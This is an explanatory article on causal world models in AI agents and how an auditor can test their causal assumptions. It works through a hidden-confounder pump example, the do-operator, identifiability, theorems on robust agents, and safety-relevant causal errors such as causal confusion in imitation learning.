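# Auditing the Causal Assumptions in AI Agents' World Models

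## Causal models and a worked example

A world model is whatever an AI agent uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict what will happen, including after its own actions. An agent that plans picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so its choices depend on beliefs about cause and effect. Those beliefs usually come from records of past behaviour, in which two events may occur together because one causes the other or because something else causes both. An agent can therefore predict its records perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when it acts.

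A causal audit checks an agent's causal assumptions against data, experiments or stated bounds on error. Epidemiologists have long asked a similar question about how far an unrecorded difference between patients could distort a study of a treatment. Machine-learning researchers have approached the problem by asking when a trained model recovers the mechanisms that generated its data. Both groups use the language of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop.

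### World models in agents

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, define a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. In symbols it is a probability distribution

p(next state, next observation, reward | current state, action).

An agent can apply the prediction repeatedly to simulate a whole sequence of actions and estimate its total reward before taking the first one.

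The predictions take different forms. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) builds a learned simulator of the video game Minecraft and trains an agent inside it to obtain diamonds, using only recorded play. The robot planner in *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a latent predictor, which forecasts compressed features instead of images. It searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to an encoded picture of the goal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains language models to write out what an agent would observe after its next action, such as the text a computer terminal would return after a command.

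The best-known weakness of such models is inaccuracy. Small errors in the predicted dynamics accumulate over a long imagined sequence, and the agent may learn to exploit them, a problem Zidan and colleagues call model bias. Zholus and colleagues found that as they used more computation in training, prediction error fell in a regular way and success on robot tasks rose.

Another weakness is that the agent's predictions may not be causal. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, observe that researchers use "world model" both for systems that forecast what is likely to come next and for systems that represent causal mechanisms. A causal world model predicts how the world responds to interventions, as well as what tends to occur together. The vertical bar in the formula above means "given that", which does not specify whether the agent chose the action or found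 it in a record. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent that has only seen one plant run in one way has not shown that it can adapt to such changes.

### The pump

In this example, an agent at a plant decides before each heavy shift whether to throttle a pump (cut its flow). It learned from the logs of the human operators who used to make this decision. Each log entry records the action A (1 if the operator throttled the pump, 0 if not) and the outcome Y (1 if the pump failed during the shift, 0 if not). The log does not record wear, U, which is present in half of the pumps.

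The operators could hear a worn pump, and they acted on what they heard. They throttled 80% of worn pumps and 20% of sound ones. For every thousand pumps the full picture is this:

| Pump and action | Pumps | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn, throttled | 400 | 0.30 | 120 |
| Worn, left alone | 100 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Sound, throttled | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Sound, left alone | 400 | 0.10 | 40 |

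Throttling helps worn pumps and it helps sound pumps. The agent, though, has only the totals. Of the 500 throttled pumps 125 failed, and of the 500 that operators left alone 80 failed. Written as conditional probabilities:

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25

P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.16

The weights here are the shares of worn and sound pumps. Four in five throttled pumps were worn, compared with one in five unthrottled pumps.

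The agent learns both rates exactly. A larger log would only confirm them, and so would the standard check of predicting held-out entries, because those entries come from the same operators with the same habits. If the agent then treats the two rates as effects of its own choice, throttling appears to raise the risk of failure by nine percentage points, and the agent stops throttling pumps.

### Graphs, mechanisms and the do-operator

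A directed causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. The pump's graph has three arrows: U → A, because wear influenced the operators; U → Y, because worn pumps fail more; and A → Y, because throttling changes the risk. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the real assumptions in such a graph are the missing arrows. Drawing an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be weak, whereas omitting one assumes there is none. The agent in effect uses a graph with only the arrow A → Y, and its error comes from omitting U and the two arrows that start there.

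A structural causal model adds the mechanisms. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it consists of background variables, whose values come from outside the model; inner variables; a function for each inner variable that computes its value from its parents and the background; and a probability distribution over the background. One structural model of the pump treats wear as background and has two functions:

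A ← 1 if N₁ < 0.2 + 0.6 × U, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if N₂ < r(U, A), otherwise 0

N₁ and N₂ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for everything else that influences an operator or breaks a pump, and r(U, A) is the failure rate from the table. The sign ← means that the right side determines the left, but not the reverse. Changing the wear therefore changes the failure rate, but repairing a failure doesn't change the wear that preceded it.

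An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the structural model one strikes out the function for A, writes A ← a in its place and leaves everything else as it was. In the graph the arrow U → A disappears. To get the new failure rates, start from the way the full probability splits up along the graph:

P(u, a, y) = P(u) × P(a | u) × P(y | a, u)

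The middle factor describes the operators' habits. The intervention replaces those habits, so the factor drops out, and adding up over worn and sound pumps leaves

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(u) × P(y | a, u), summing over u.

With the pump's numbers:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

Throttling lowers the risk by 7.5 points. (The value 0.25 appears in both pairs of rates by coincidence.) This calculation uses the same four failure rates from the table as the earlier one and differs only in how it weights worn and sound pumps. The logged rates weight them by their shares among pumps that received the same action, P(u | a), while the interventional rates use their shares among all pumps, P(u).

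Wear is a hidden confounder here, meaning an unrecorded common cause of an action and an outcome. Under the operators, 205 of every 1,000 pumps failed. If an agent left every pump alone, 250 would fail, which is worse than the result of the operators whose logs it studied. Throttling every pump would reduce failures to 175. Regret is the expected utility that a policy loses compared with the best available policy. If each failure counts as a loss of one and throttling itself loses no utility, the agent's regret is 0.25 − 0.175 = 0.075 per pump.

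The error can also run the other way. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population occurs only in people with natural resistance to the disease. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet the survival rate would be 25% if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. The drug harms patients on average, but it looks excellent in the records because doctors give it mainly to people who were likely to live anyway.

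According to Kori and Russo, a world model's prediction "given action a" equals the effect of do(a) if the actions in the data were random or, more generally, if no unrecorded common cause of action and outcome remains once one knows the state. Each action must also sometimes occur in each state, and the recorded outcome of an action must be the one that setting the action would have produced. Otherwise, they write, the prediction is "only a predictive conditional", as it is for the pump agent.

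### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. The first, association, concerns what one observation indicates about another. For example, sales data alone can show that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss (Pearl, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, 2018). For the pump, the associational question is what fraction of throttled pumps failed, and the answer is 0.25.

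Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted, such as how often pumps would fail if the agent throttled them all. Finding the answer, 0.175, requires either an experiment or an assumption about why the operators acted as they did.

A counterfactual question asks how a particular past case would have gone under a different action. Suppose a worn pump failed after the agent left it alone, and the plant's insurer wants to know whether throttling would have prevented the failure. In the structural model above, a worn pump left alone fails when N₂ is below 0.40, and a throttled one fails when N₂ is below 0.30, so three quarters of the pumps that failed would have failed anyway. If we change one mechanism so that a throttled worn pump fails when N₂ is above 0.70, its failure rate is still 0.30, and every experiment on throttling would give the same rates as before. But throttling would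 then have saved every worn pump that failed when left alone. Two models can therefore give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different answers about whether the agent's choice was to blame for a failure.

In the drug example, the counterfactual question is what share of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The answer, calculated from the full structural model, is about 2%. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can give the drug to patients who have already died.

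If a model is enough to answer counterfactual questions, it is also enough to answer questions about interventions and associations. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in their causal hierarchy theorem that the reverse is almost never true.

### Models that fit the same log

Patterns of independence in a log may not identify a single causal graph, however long the log is. Suppose that wear makes a pump vibrate and vibration sets off an alarm (wear → vibration → alarm). Wear and the alarm are then associated overall, but independent among pumps with the same level of vibration. The reversed chain, wear ← vibration ← alarm, implies the same pattern, and so does the fork wear ← vibration → alarm. These three graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply exactly the same independences, and Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) note in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based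 Causal Discovery* that no set of independence tests can distinguish between them.

When two separate causes share an effect, they produce a pattern of dependence that no chain or fork can. If wear and a blocked inlet both make pumps vibrate, and neither affects the other, they are independent across all pumps but dependent among pumps that vibrate, since a vibrating pump with a clear inlet is more likely to be worn. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures, in which arrows from two unconnected causes meet at a common effect.

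The pump log has only two columns, and they are correlated. A → Y and Y → A are Markov equivalent, so the correlation cannot show which way the arrow points. The order of events can, because operators acted before the shift. Hidden wear is harder to deal with. Averin and colleagues show that a search procedure which assumes no unrecorded common causes will draw a direct link between two variables that a hidden cause connects. Procedures that allow for hidden causes avoid the false link by leaving the connection ambiguous. This accurately reflects the uncertainty, but the agent still cannot determine from the result whether to throttle.

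Even with a wear column, statistics alone could not have determined the causal order of the variables. An arrow connects every pair of the three variables U, A and Y, so there is no independence to test, and all six possible orderings fit the data equally well. The plant's engineers could pick the right ordering because they know that wear came before the operator's decision and the decision came before the failure.

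Identifiability makes the general point precise. A quantity is identifiable when the available kind of data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, however large the sample. In Pearl's formal version, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data must also agree on the quantity. To show that something is not identifiable, then, one needs only a pair of models that agree on the data and disagree on the quantity. The pump log supplies a trio:

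| Model | Logged rate, throttled | Logged rate, left alone | Rate under do(A = 1) | Rate under do(A = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling damages pumps; wear plays no part | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Throttling does nothing; worn pumps fail at 0.28, sound ones at 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Throttling protects pumps; rates as in the plant | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

The agent uses the model in the top row. All three models belong to one equivalence class, meaning that the available kind of data cannot distinguish them, and they imply opposite recommendations or none in particular. If the log did record wear, and if nothing else influenced both operators and failures, the weighted sum given earlier would identify the effect of throttling. The second condition is a causal assumption that cannot be verified from the log. Pearl contrasts such assumptions with ordinary statistical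 uncertainty. A poor initial guess about a failure rate matters less as entries accumulate, while a wrong causal assumption does as much harm after a million entries as after a hundred.

### What an auditor would want to know

An auditor examining the agent before it takes over the plant has the log, the agent and perhaps some access to the pumps. The auditor does not have the table of four failure rates, which makes the mistake obvious, and may never have considered wear.

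An auditor first needs to know how the agent interprets its numbers. The values 0.25 and 0.16 correctly describe what happened under the operators, and they are harmful only if the agent treats them as the results of its own actions. If the agent is built from a neural network, it may have no labelled variable for "throttle", let alone for the condition of a pump, where the auditor could check this.

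In the plant example, the auditor would want to know what the operators were responding to, whether the log captured it, and whether any pattern in the available data would look different if the agent's causal graph were wrong. Because almost any log leaves something out, the auditor also has to judge whether a hidden confounder could be strong enough to change the agent's decision. If the operators' habit had been weaker, throttling would have looked less useful than it is but not harmful, and the agent would still have throttled.

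The auditor may also overlook a cause. Misspecification means that the true process lies outside the set of models that the agent or the auditor is considering. For example, an auditor who asks for a wear column could still miss that operators throttled more often on night shifts, when a small fault is more likely to go unnoticed until the pump fails.

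## Whether capable agents have causal world models

An auditor has to find an agent's causal assumptions before checking them. Some agents, like the Minecraft player of Hafner and colleagues, contain a separate simulator that the auditor can run. Many others are a single neural network that turns observations into actions. Several theorems published since 2024 show that if an agent of either kind performs well enough in enough situations, it must have a model of its environment, at least in the sense that someone could calculate the model from its choices. The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on how well, and in how many situations, an agent must perform for the theorems to apply.

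### Agents that adapt to shifts

Richens and Everitt use a causal graph with chance variables that describe the environment, a decision, and a utility that depends on the decision and some of the chance variables. The chance variables include every common cause, though the agent may see only a few of these variables. The environment then shifts, and the agent is told what has changed and must choose well without retraining. The result also covers agents that aren't told, because an agent that copes with unannounced shifts could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement.

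The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. For example, the rule might fix the variable at a constant, add a constant to it, or swap yes and no. Defining such a change doesn't require knowing the causal graph. The theorems also require mixtures, in which one local intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The agent must do well under every mixture, on every chance variable, including the ones it cannot see.

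The decision must also be unmediated, meaning it may affect utility directly but not by changing the environment. Forecasting and classification meet this condition, while most control tasks don't. And the best policy must depend on the state of the environment, a condition called domain dependence. The pump task doesn't meet it, because throttling reduces failures among worn and sound pumps alike. An agent that always throttled would have no regret under any mix of worn and sound pumps, without needing to know anything about wear.

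Richens and Everitt proved that, under these conditions, the optimal policies for all the shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions occur when effects balance exactly, such as when a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. They also proved the converse for approximate models, that someone with a slightly wrong causal model can find policies for every shift, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error.

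### Reading a probability from a switching point

The proof is a procedure that an auditor could in principle carry out, given the agent's choices, its utility function and a list of the variables. Suppose the plant has an agent that only forecasts whether a pump will vibrate during the next shift. It scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, and its forecasts don't affect the pumps. The auditor can observe neither wear nor vibration, and wants to know whether the agent's policy reflects an effect of wear on vibration. In fact 70% of sound pumps stay still and 10% of worn pumps do. (The numbers come from an example that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, work through.)

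The auditor tells the agent that every pump is sound, and it forecasts "still". Next the auditor describes a mixture: with probability q the pump is sound, and with probability 1 − q someone forces it to vibrate. The expected scores are

forecast "still": 0.7q

forecast "vibrates": 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q

"Vibrates" is the better forecast when q is small, and "still" is better when q is near 1. An optimal agent switches at q = 1/1.4 = 5/7, where the two forecasts are equally good. The auditor can find this point by trying many random values of q and counting how often the agent forecasts "vibrates". If a share p of sound pumps stays still, and p is more than half, the switch comes at q = 1/(2p), so a switch at 5/7 means that p = 0.7.

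For worn pumps the agent's forecast is "vibrates", so the auditor mixes in pumps that someone holds still. The agent now switches at q = 5/9, which means 90% of worn pumps vibrate and 10% stay still. Changing only the wear moved the share of still pumps from 70% to 10%, so there must be an arrow from wear to vibration.

The auditor can then work out how common wear is, using only forecasts about something else. If half of the pumps are worn, 60% vibrate overall, and an agent facing the usual mix of pumps switches at q = 5/6. Given the two rates that the auditor already has, only an even split between worn and sound pumps fits this switching point. The general proof moves up the graph in the same way, from the variables that feed into the utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

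An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret never exceeds δ, the observed switch lies within a factor of 1 ± δ/Δ of the true one, where Δ is the difference in utility between the two decisions under the reference intervention. Here Δ is 1, because when someone forces a pump to vibrate, one forecast is certainly right and the other certainly wrong. Instead of being 0.70, the auditor's estimate for sound pumps could fall anywhere from 0.67 to 0.74 with δ = 0.05, or from 0.64 to 0.78 with δ = 0.10. Richens and Everitt proved that, in general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with regret when regret is small.

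This error hides weak causal links. Suppose that 66% of worn pumps stayed still, instead of 10%. With δ = 0.05, the estimate for worn pumps could fall between 0.63 and 0.69, which overlaps with the range for sound pumps. The auditor could not tell an effect of wear from a lapse by the agent, so the procedure would leave the arrow out. The procedure never adds a false arrow, but a missing arrow means only that any effect there is small compared with the agent's regret.

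Richens and Everitt tried a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They calculated the best decision and had a simulated agent make it, except when the worse decision was within the regret bound, in which case the agent chose at random. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the procedure identified the correct causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. So the procedure can work even when the agent is fairly error-prone, at least with two variables. Because they didn't train any agents, the experiment doesn't test whether trained agents meet the theorem's conditions.

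### Agents that change their environment

The pump agent does more than forecast, since throttling changes what happens to the pump. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that an agent that adapts to shifts must have learned the causal model even when its actions affect its environment. The paper also identified conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

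The method for recovering the model in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) requires the auditor to already know the arrows immediately around the decision and the probabilities of every variable that the decision directly affects. For the pump, those probabilities are the failure rates for each combination of wear and throttling, which are exactly what the auditor would like to check. The algorithm then fills in the rest of the graph. It also assumes that the agent is optimal under every shift, and Ceriscioli and Mohan left agents with some regret to later work.

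Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state in full, the rules never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the policy alone, Richens and colleagues showed how to calculate the probability P of each next state after each action, with an error of at most

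√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.065 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For an event with probability 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is almost five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know nothing about a rare kind of failure.

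The method relies on either-or goals. In the pump example, the agent has to throttle for 100 shifts and commit at the start to either "at most k failures" or "more than k failures". As k rises, the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" near the number of failures it expects. An agent that knew the true failure rate under throttling, 0.175, would switch at about 17 or 18, while one that mistook the logged rate of 0.25 for the effect of throttling would switch at about 25.

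Strictly, the theorem does not cover the pump agent, which cannot observe wear and is not competent. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that fits an audit better. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, correct or not, the same algorithm returns that model with the same bound on error. The drawback is that an auditor has to assume the agent has such a model and acts on it consistently.

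The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues constructed one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them. For a one-step goal, an agent needs to know only which action is more likely to work, and the same ranking is right for many different odds. The pump agent decides one shift at a time. Its refusal to throttle shows that it ranks leaving the pump alone above throttling, but not whether it estimates the difference at one percentage point or nine. The forecasting agent also made single decisions, but the auditor could vary the odds by changing the mixture. Long goals provide similar information because the agent must judge how often something will happen.

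In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random behaviour and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' policies. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the conditions of the theorem. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

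The recovered model does not include causal links between variables at the same moment. If a pump's state consists of its vibration and its alarm, the same transition probabilities almost always fit both vibration setting off the alarm and the alarm causing the vibration. An agent can therefore plan for any goal in an unchanged plant without knowing which is the cause. If an engineer disconnected the alarm, the agent would need to know. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

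### Average performance and hidden states

Few agents have low regret on every goal, and many choose their actions partly at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved selection theorems, which derive facts about an agent's internal structure from how well it performs. These theorems require low regret only on average over a specified family of tasks, and they allow random choices. When the agent can see the full state, its choices again yield approximate transition probabilities. Part of the error shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part is proportional to the average regret and remains however long the goals are.

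To interpret these probabilities causally, Nayebi adds the assumption that choosing an action in the environment amounts to do(a). Any mismatch between the two adds to the error. This assumption fails in the pump log. Nayebi also proves that the recovered probabilities, even if exact, are not enough to answer counterfactual questions such as the insurer's.

When part of the state is hidden, an agent's yes-or-no bets reveal too little about the probabilities it assigns. The best bet about a random pump is "worn" whether 60% or 90% of pumps are worn. Nayebi constructed two environments with different probabilities in which the best yes-or-no bet is the same for every possible test. The remedy is to have the agent choose between a prize if the event happens and a lottery for the same prize with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. The agent should switch between the two options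 where the lottery's chance equals the probability it assigns to the event.

With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an agent with no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15, which is larger than the gap between the pump's two logged failure rates. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that an auditor would need a very consistent agent to measure an effect as small as that gap.

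An agent also needs memory when part of the environment's state is hidden. Two pumps may give the same reading today after different histories. If those histories call for confident bets in opposite directions, an agent that treats them alike must do badly on at least one. An agent with low average regret therefore cannot have a memory that merges many such pairs of histories. Goyal and Yadav reach a related result for environments that an investigator can restart, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. By restarting, the investigator can recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly, and imperfect restarts add only a small error.

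### How far the argument reaches

All of these theorems assume broad competence. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The full theorem assumes that an agent can make good decisions under every possible shift in every relevant variable, whereas real agents have faced only a few shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have part of the causal model, but they don't calculate how large a part. Similarly, in Nayebi's results, good performance on a family of tasks requires an agent to make only the distinctions that those tasks test.

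The theorems also do not show that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and without that model it cannot be robust. The pump agent's log does not identify the effect of throttling, so the agent goes wrong at the first distribution shift, when its own decisions replace the operators'.

The theorems are also hard to use in practice to certify an agent. To show that regret is low under a shift, an auditor has to know the best achievable result under that shift, which takes either an experiment or a causal model the auditor already trusts. With either of these, the auditor could often check the effect of throttling directly. The procedures are more useful for finding out what an agent assumes than for proving that its assumptions are correct.

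Even an agent that meets every condition has a causal model only in a limited sense. A giant lookup table that listed the best decision for every shift would satisfy the theorem of Richens and Everitt, although it would do no planning and nothing in it would resemble a graph. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. Their result is still stronger than the classical theorems of decision theory, which show that a consistent agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs and preferences. One can sometimes fit such beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, but the model that Richens and colleagues recover from a competent agent has to match the real environment.

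Sceptics hold that an agent can perform well by using heuristics, without any coherent model. "Always throttle" is such a heuristic, and it is optimal at this plant. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from constant interaction with it. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of agents trained without an explicit model has largely supported this view, and that people also handle many new situations with quick rules of thumb. Richens and Everitt also accept that a deep-learning system may find good policies for many real tasks without causal knowledge.

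The theorems are consistent with this position, because heuristics that worked under every shift would encode a causal model, but heuristics that work in the situations an agent usually meets need not. The experiments by Richens and Everitt and by Richens and colleagues used small artificial environments, so they offer little evidence about which description fits a large deployed agent. An auditor would do better to assume that the agent's causal knowledge is reliable only where training or testing has required it, and to look for gaps elsewhere. Other researchers have begun to probe trained models directly for a coherent world model.

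### What an auditor can examine

An auditor may be able to see only the agent's choices, as with a commercial system whose weights are private. If the auditor can also set goals, describe shifts or offer lotteries, the points at which the agent switches choices reveal the probabilities it assumes. For example, the auditor could offer the pump agent a bonus for throttling, measured in failures. An agent that treated the logged rates as effects would start to throttle when the bonus reached 0.09. An agent that knew the true effects would throttle without a bonus, and would stop only if the penalty for throttling exceeded 0.075. This test reveals the total effect the agent assumes, but not the reasons behind it. Telling the agent that every pump is new would show whether wear matters to its decisions, but the pump agent cannot take in that information. The method can also underestimate an agent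 that has a good model but plans badly. An agent's choices under the shifts tested put only limited bounds on its choices under other shifts.

If the agent has a separate model that the auditor can query, the auditor doesn't need to infer probabilities from the agent's choices. The auditor can enter a state and an action and read the prediction, even for states that the agent rarely visits. The pump agent's model would return the two logged rates, but the auditor would still need to check that the planner treats them as effects. A model that predicts only the next state leaves out causal links within a single moment, as do the models that Richens and colleagues recover.

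An agent built on a language model can also state its beliefs. The auditor can ask it what would happen if it throttled every pump, why the operators throttled some and not others, or whether a particular failure was avoidable. Asking is the easiest way to learn what the agent believes about causal reasons and counterfactuals. But the theorems are about choices, and a fluent answer may have little to do with how the agent acts. Language models do well on tests of causal reasoning, but Richens and Everitt note that researchers disagree about whether the models actually reason causally. The auditor can use Nayebi's lotteries to partly check whether the agent's answers match its choices, by comparing the probability it states with the probability at which it switches.

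An auditor with access to the agent's internal activations can look for the model that the agent actually uses. Interpretability researchers typically train a probe, a small program that reads a feature such as the position of a game piece from the network's activations. They then alter the feature inside the network and see whether the agent behaves as if the world had changed. Since the activations determine the policy, they contain at least as much information as the agent's choices, and they may reveal knowledge that doesn't show in those choices because the agent plans poorly. Richens and colleagues note that probes usually recover a description of the current state and not the rules by which it changes, that they may need retraining whenever the agent or its environment changes, and that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the probe. Training a probe for wear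 would also require examples of pumps labelled as worn or sound, and the plant's log has no such labels.

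## Causal errors that make an agent unsafe

Every world model contains errors, but most of them never affect what the agent does, so an auditor needs a rule for deciding which to pursue. A causal error is safety-relevant if correcting it would change the agent's choice in a situation the agent can reach, and if that change would alter expected harm by more than a stated threshold.

### Which errors matter

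To write this as a formula, let m be the agent's model. The auditor doesn't know the true model but can draw up a set W of plausible ones. For each model w in W, compare two actions in situation s: a(m, s), which the agent picks when it plans with its own model, and a(w, s), which it would pick if it planned with w. Let H_w(s, a) be the expected harm of action a if w is true. The harm due to the error is then

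D(w, s) = H_w(s, a(m, s)) − H_w(s, a(w, s)).

The auditor should treat the error as safety-relevant if

max D(w, s) > τ,

where τ is the threshold and the maximum runs over every w in W and every situation s that the agent can reach if w is true. When the correction leaves the agent's choice unchanged, D is zero.

For the pump agent, W can be the three models that fit the log equally well. Harm is the probability of failure, and the agent always leaves the pump alone.

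| Plausible model | Failure rate under the agent's choice | Failure rate under the corrected choice | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling damages pumps | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Throttling does nothing | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Throttling protects pumps | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.075 |

The error is safety-relevant if τ = 0.05, or five extra failures per hundred pumps, but not if τ = 0.10. If throttling has no effect, the agent's estimate is off by nine percentage points, but the error causes no harm.

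Taking the maximum is cautious. An auditor who thought the three models equally likely and averaged D would get 0.025 and pass the agent at τ = 0.05, but nothing in the log supports those probabilities. The threshold also has to suit the scale of the deployment. A limit of 0.10 per pump would permit 75 extra failures per thousand pumps. An auditor who left the protective model out of W would find no harm at any threshold.

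Reachability has to depend on w because an agent can end up in a situation that its model rules out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from its sensors. The robot's model predicts a clear path and so rules out a collision. The paper also points out that a model can contain everything an agent needs for its task but lack something it needs for safety. Two histories may predict the same reward but differ in a variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

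Other omissions can be harmless, depending on how the auditor measures harm. Richens and Everitt's reconstruction theorem has an exception for a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. Suppose repairs take 10 hours in dry weather, and either 6 or 14 hours with equal probability in wet weather. An agent that minimises expected repair time can ignore the weather, and D is zero. But if a tank overflows after 12 hours without a pump, half the failures in wet weather cause a flood, and the agent has a much stronger reason to prevent wet-weather failures.

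### Kinds of causal error

An agent's causal graph may lack a link or have one backwards. If two pumps share a pipe, throttling one may push more water through the other. An agent that doesn't know this may overload the second pump while trying to protect the first. An agent that thinks a pump's alarm causes its vibration might disconnect the alarm to steady the pump.

Wear is a hidden confounder, and it misleads the agent even though every rate in the log is accurate. A missing variable doesn't have to be a common cause, as the robot's obstacle shows. The most worrying case is an unmodelled harm. Suppose the pump cools a reactor, and the log records pump failures but not the reactor's temperature. Even an agent that knew the true failure rates would throttle the pump and overheat the reactor. To correct this error, the operators would have to include temperature in both the model and the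 agent's objective. If the agent already knew about the temperature but its objective ignored it, the fault would lie in the objective, and a better causal model wouldn't help.

A mechanism that fits the training data may not hold outside its range. If operators in the training data never cut the flow by more than a third, a model that extends the trend may recommend a cut so deep that the pump overheats. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives a similar example from driving. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility drops below the levels tested or when a sensor degrades.

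Selection in the data can be just as misleading. Suppose the plant makes a log entry only if an operator throttled the pump or the pump failed. Out of every thousand pumps, the log then contains 500 throttled ones, of which 125 failed, and 80 others, all of which failed. Throttling appears to cut the failure rate from 100% to 25%, a reduction ten times its true effect. The agent would throttle, which is the right choice at this plant. But it would still throttle if the lost production cost as much as 0.2 failures per shift, even though throttling would no longer be worthwhile.

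### Causal confusion

An agent can learn a causal link backwards even from flawless demonstrations. In imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded observations, then acts on its predictions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a picture of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, but the network drives badly on the road because the light comes on only after it has braked. The second network drives well because it can't use the light and has to base its braking on pedestrians.

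This confusion arises easily because an expert's past actions affect what the expert observes next and also tend to resemble the expert's next action. For example, a driver who braked a moment ago is probably still braking. As with the pump log, held-out recordings don't reveal the mistake.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One imitator received the usual observations. Another also received the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Both had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. When the imitators performed the tasks themselves, the one given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the other, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the held-out actions better than the other but earned less reward.

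An earlier experiment with a realistic driving game showed the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely.

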